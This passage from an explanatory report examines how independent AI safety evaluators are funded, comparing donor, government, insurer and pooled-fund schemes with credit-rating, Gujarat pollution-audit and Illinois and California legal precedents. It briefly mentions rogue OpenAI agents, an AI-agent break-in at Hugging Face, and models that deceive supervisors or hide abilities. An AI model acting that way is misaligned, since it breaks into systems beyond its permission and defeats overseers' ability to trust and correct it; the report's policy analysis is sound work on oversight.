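These answers address the ties to companies better than the ties to effective altruism. An evaluator can refuse every company's money and still share the outlook of a movement that takes AI catastrophe very seriously. Critics can fairly ask whether donors have selected evaluators who already agree with them, even though a shared outlook isn't a financial conflict of interest.

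More varied funding might not have prevented the attacks. METR already had support from established foundations such as Packard and Pew. The critics were also concerned about evaluators' friends and past jobs, which a new donor wouldn't change.

Berger told Smith that effective altruism "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he still defends its aim of using evidence to do as much good as possible. He said many of his staff come from outside the movement. The practical danger for evaluators is that officials will ignore a sound report because of who paid for it, or give the work to less experienced evaluators. Curi mentions business contractors such as Booz Allen as another option, along with Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. These reviewers would also have conflicts of interest.

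### Would donors from Anthropic think alike?

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised money to charity and could add thousands of new donors, but one critic within effective altruism argues that they may behave like a single donor. The movement encouraged people to work on AI safety, some of them joined Anthropic, and their shares made them rich. Many will now take advice from the same charities and grantmakers. They also share an employer, friends, sources of information and a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

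On this account, groups whose work fits with Anthropic's plans would find money more easily than groups that want the company to stop, without anyone needing to give an order. Anthropic's hiring could strengthen the effect, because people who already agree with the company are more likely to apply.

If the donors' mistakes had a correlation of 0.3, the formula for correlated errors would make 1,000 donors equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones (1,000/(1 + 999 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3). The 0.3 is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real figure.

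The critic concedes that the argument is weakest where it moves from many donors' separate preferences to "structural capture", in which groups can no longer produce findings that threaten their funders' interests. Anthropic has thousands of employees, some of whom disagree with its policies and may give to its opponents. Governments are spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have started to fund it. Grantmakers may also have safeguards that the critic doesn't know about.

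The critic also made predictions for the next five years. If the argument is right, money from Anthropic shares should exceed 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than average. METR should also grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds other large funders. So far, METR's $71 million in new commitments in six months doesn't fit the prediction about its growth. The prediction about groups that recommend binding limits is a weak test, because donors might avoid a campaign group simply for being ineffective in their view.

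A fall in share prices could affect all these donors at once, even if they disagree on other matters. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion to give. Paying out 10% a year would provide $37 billion for all causes, or $18.5 billion if the shares lost half their value.

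TNW argues that a crash would shrink the money for checking AI companies just as the need for checks grew. The loss of funding is plausible, given what happened to Open Philanthropy when Meta's shares fell. The greater need for checks is less certain, because a crash might push companies to cut their safety work but might also slow the development of dangerous models. Donors could reduce the risk to funding by selling shares early and holding the proceeds in other assets.

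### Government money

Public funding doesn't depend on one company's share price, and a government can support evaluators that private donors dislike. METR already receives money from the UK institute and the European AI Office. Public funding would also suit think tanks that don't want to rely on an American foundation.

But governments' priorities change too. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2024 review that politicians had shown less interest in AI safety that year than in 2023, and that France had renamed the next international AI safety summit the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus away from safety. In 2026 the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. An American evaluator that relied on federal money would have depended on officials who doubted the need for it.

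Private donors can't always protect a public programme from such changes. Open Philanthropy had supported Development Innovation Ventures, a programme within the US foreign aid agency USAID that tested and expanded promising health and development projects. The programme was the largest grantee in a $150 million scheme for backing other grantmakers. When turmoil at USAID halted it in early 2025, Open Philanthropy had to look for other ways to continue the work.

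## How could evaluators be paid without depending on the companies they test?

Many reformers want AI companies to pay for evaluation through a scheme the companies don't control, because donors can run short of money and governments can change their priorities. A company that pays an evaluator now usually chooses it too. This arrangement is called the issuer-pays model, after the credit rating business, where a bond's issuer pays an agency to judge how likely the issuer is to repay.

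### How the issuer-pays model failed before 2008

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, but when the US housing market collapsed, many top-rated securities turned out to contain risky mortgages. Payment by the banks was only one cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers might default at the same time, and the agencies could have made that mistake whoever was paying.

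Shopping around for an auditor can distort results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three AI auditors each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A company that can try all three and publish only a pass has a 49% chance of getting an unsafe model passed (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% if it has to accept one auditor's verdict.

Auditors also have a reason to be less careful if companies can choose the cheapest auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The writer is an auditor who would benefit from this, but the argument applies wherever buyers need a certificate more than an accurate answer.

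The credit rating agencies had official recognition from the US government, so licensing assessors isn't enough if companies can still choose among them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to some securities. Congress replaced that requirement with a study in the final Dodd-Frank Act, and issuers generally still choose and pay their agencies.

### The experiment with pollution auditors

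The best evidence that a different payment scheme can make auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment with 473 industrial plants. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new scheme with four changes:

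- Each plant got an auditor at random.
- The auditors' pay came from a central pool.
- The fee was fixed in advance, at a level that covered the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% actually did. Auditors therefore wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants.

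Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new scheme also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

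Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. For example, random assignment might have achieved much less without back-checks. Gujarat's regulator still found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment in 2015.

### What could carry over to AI

Central payment and fixed fees would be the easiest parts to copy, since they need only a fund and a price list. Random assignment is harder to copy because Gujarat's auditors all took similar readings with standard equipment, whereas an evaluator who specialises in biological weapons may not be able to judge whether a model deceives its supervisors. A fund could still choose at random among the evaluators qualified for each subject.

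Back-checks would work well for fixed tests, because a second team can rerun them on the same version of the model. They would work less well for a judgment such as METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because nobody would know the correct figure to compare the two teams' estimates with.

Forensic science offers a partial solution. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. For instance, a fund could give several evaluators a model with a planted flaw and see which of them found it. Because the fund would know the right answer, it could reward accuracy, as the Gujarat scheme did in its second year. However, evaluators who are good at finding planted flaws may be worse at finding flaws that nobody has thought of.

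### Payment schemes in other industries

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing schemes. The table compares five of them by who controls the money and the choice of assessor.

| Scheme | Who collects the money | Who picks the assessor | Who can stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors | The PCAOB, through a compulsory fee on public companies and broker-dealers | Each company picks its auditor; the PCAOB decides which audits to inspect | The companies can't; the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget |
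| US drug-review fees | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA uses its own reviewers | Congress, which has to renew the fees every five years |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The institute, from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | The institute's research committee; a separate committee reviews the results | Either sponsor could stop contributing |
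| Skilled-person reviews of UK financial firms | The reviewer or the regulator, from the firm under review | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | The firm can't, once the regulator has ordered a review |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts | A trust that Meta funds | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped to choose other members | Meta can't take back money in the trust, but can refuse to add more |

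The PCAOB is an incomplete model for AI because its compulsory fee pays only for checking auditors' work, and public companies still choose and pay the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026), the head of a firm that sells AI assessments also asks who would audit the AI auditors. Such a body could catch careless work, but evaluators would still need to win clients.

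Drug-review fees go further, since the FDA does the review itself and a company can't get its money back if the decision goes against it. But drug companies still have some influence, because they negotiate with the FDA over its deadlines and other goals before each renewal of the fee program. The fees have made the FDA partly dependent on the industry as a whole, even though it doesn't depend on any one applicant.

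The Health Effects Institute separates the people who choose the research from those who review it, and keeps both groups separate from the sponsors. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine-particle pollution to early deaths. Industry groups had challenged the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. This is evidence that a body that takes industry money can reach conclusions the industry dislikes, though one case can't show how often that happens.

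A skilled-person review would suit a specific worry, such as a break-in by a company's AI agents. A regulator could order the review without the company's invitation and make the company pay for it. For routine evaluation, a trust like Meta's would give more security while the money lasted. Meta initially put in $130 million and promised more in May 2026. As such a trust runs low, its staff have more reason to avoid annoying the company that refills it.

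### A compulsory fund or a voluntary clearinghouse

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund. A law would require AI companies to pay into it in advance, on a sliding scale that takes account of how much evaluation their models need. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would hold the money, and a public body would approve the budget and fees.

For each assessment, evaluators would submit a plan stating the question, their methods and the evidence they need. An allocation committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, and would assign the work by rotation or competition. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

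The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, without seeing the findings. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable report or for finding more faults. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

This resembles the Gujarat scheme, except that evaluators would compete partly on price. An evaluator could win work by planning fewer tests and bidding less than a careful rival, as long as its plan passed the first check. Fixed fees would remove that incentive, but someone would have to estimate the cost of assessments that nobody has done before. A fund could start by taking bids for new kinds of assessment, then set fixed fees once it knew what the work cost.

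*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Garcia and Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body, funded by an opt-in fee from companies, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Assignment would stop participating companies from choosing a lenient auditor, but a company that feared a harsh report might be able to stay out. The scheme would therefore need to offer something companies value, such as easier access to government contracts.

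A fund would need only a small share of the companies' money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each. If five companies each spent $50 billion in a year, the fund would receive $125 million, about 15 times what METR spent in 2024. Under the plan, the industry's Frontier Model Forum would start the fund and an independent nonprofit would run it. Assessors would have to switch to assessing a different company after a set period, so that they didn't become too attached to one.

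The fund would have to cover computing as well as staff. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. If the fund paid only salaries, evaluators would still depend on the companies for gifts of this size. The fund's administrator could buy the tokens at the normal price, or the law could require companies to supply them.

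### Could insurers or governments pay instead?

Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy than most payers, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, told Fortune in January 2026 that insurers could require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that rely on their models. Large customers could demand audits too.

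Insurers may need the audits they are supposed to pay for before they can judge the risks. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), they had no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurers also have the least incentive to assess the largest disasters. An insurer with $10 billion can't pay out $100 billion, so it has little financial reason to care whether the possible loss is $100 billion or $500 billion. Insurers would probably be better suited to funding checks on common failures than on catastrophes.

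A government could also test models itself instead of relying on private auditors. Third Way, a think tank, calls the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release. A government tester wouldn't need to win clients, but it would still be subject to political influence. According to The Next Web, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of the centre, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic, which it was fighting. The Cato Institute (2026) also argues that government testing behind closed doors won't build public trust.

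### What the new laws say

Illinois has the first US state law requiring independent audits of large AI developers. The state's House passed it 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

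Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the issuer-pays model. The developer hires an auditor each year and may pay it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, so Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire if it still owned part of Goodfire. The clause doesn't mention stakes held by competitors, so OpenAI apparently could hire Goodfire even if Anthropic owned part of it.

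The audit clause also doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, so an auditor could follow every payment rule and still soften a report to get its contract renewed.

Illinois can already charge large developers a proportional fee to cover the cost of administering the law. If legislators extended that fee to cover the audits and had an independent body assign the auditors, the state would have something close to a pooled fund.

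California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law doesn't require anyone to use these organisations. A company can therefore skip verification, and one that wants it will presumably choose and pay its own verifier.

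Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a similar market, in which licensed verifiers compete and AI companies opt in to earn trust and legal clarity. Competition could encourage verifiers to develop better methods, but they could also compete by being lenient unless the state inspected their work and took away the licences of those who passed unsafe systems.

The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the bill mentions no rule on who chooses or pays the verifier. If developers choose, assessment would be compulsory but they could shop around, as banks could before 2008.

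### Are there enough evaluators?

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in frontier AI safety evaluation probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them, too few to give every leading developer the most rigorous kind of audit. According to the August commentary in Fortune, however, specialist evaluators, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already had much of the expertise, but no system required and rewarded its use.

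Both could be right, since a cybersecurity firm may be able to check how a company protects its models without being able to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. The shortage matters most for random assignment. Suppose a fund has eight evaluators, three of whom can test for biological weapons, and one of the three has a conflict of interest. The company then knows it will get one of the other two, and both of them know they will probably work with the company again soon.

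Steady funding should ease the shortage over time, because evaluators could hire staff without waiting for the next grant. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of the fund for training and new entrants. Until those people are ready, a law that suddenly requires many audits could lead to rushed ones.

### Who would control the fund?

Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would end their dependence on individual companies, but they would then depend on the fund. If the fund supplied all their money, whoever controlled it could influence which risks every evaluator studied.

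AI companies would have a strong reason to seek that control. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Companies could volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press objects that this would put testing inside the institutions being tested.

Companies can also influence the rules before a fund exists. Illinois legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, according to The X Radio. Companies may well know which requirements are impractical, so these changes aren't evidence of regulatory capture, but companies also have an interest in a narrow audit.

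Fixed terms for the fund's leaders and public records of who got each assignment would make the fund harder to capture. Kalkar and colleagues also want the body that licenses evaluators protected from political shifts and government salary caps. Keeping some donor and government money outside the fund would be another safeguard. An evaluator that lost the fund's support could then continue its work, and others could study risks the fund had neglected.

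### Delay

Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, according to figures cited by Kalkar and colleagues. If a fund took six weeks to choose an evaluator and the evaluation took another four, the company might release its next model before the report was ready. An assessment every six months, like the one in the FRONTIER AI Act, would miss two of every three releases at that pace.

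A fund could save time by assigning each company a team for, say, two years instead of choosing a new one for every model. The team would already know the company's systems and could start work before a release. But its members would also have longer to make friends at the company or start hoping for a job there. Rotating teams regularly and having a second team check their work would reduce that risk, but would require more of the few qualified people.

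### Audits that reassure without informing

Even an independent audit can give the public very little information. In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the developer wrote. An auditor could correctly report that a company had followed a weak framework, and readers might conclude that its models were safe.

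The value of a pass depends on how often unsafe models also pass. Suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe. A lenient audit passes 76 of the 80 safe models and 12 of the 20 unsafe ones, so 12 of its 88 passes (14%) are wrong. A strict audit passes the same 76 safe models but only two unsafe ones, so about 3% of its passes are wrong. Any given model had a 20% chance of being unsafe before either audit, so readers learn little from a lenient pass. If they respond by using the model for riskier work, they could be worse off than with no audit.

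AI evaluators don't know their own error rates nearly this well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A better payment scheme would give evaluators less reason to bias their results, but it wouldn't make a poor test informative.

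Passing an audit may also bring legal benefits. Connecticut's pilot programme lets companies that pass verification use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. If both rules applied, a careless verifier could help a company defend itself in court without facing a lawsuit over its own mistake. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

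Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company couldn't earn a pass by withholding information. They also want each public statement to explain what the evaluation covered and what its limitations were. Illinois auditors will have to describe the information they reviewed, but the developer will redact the public copy, and even the version that state officials can request may have parts missing.
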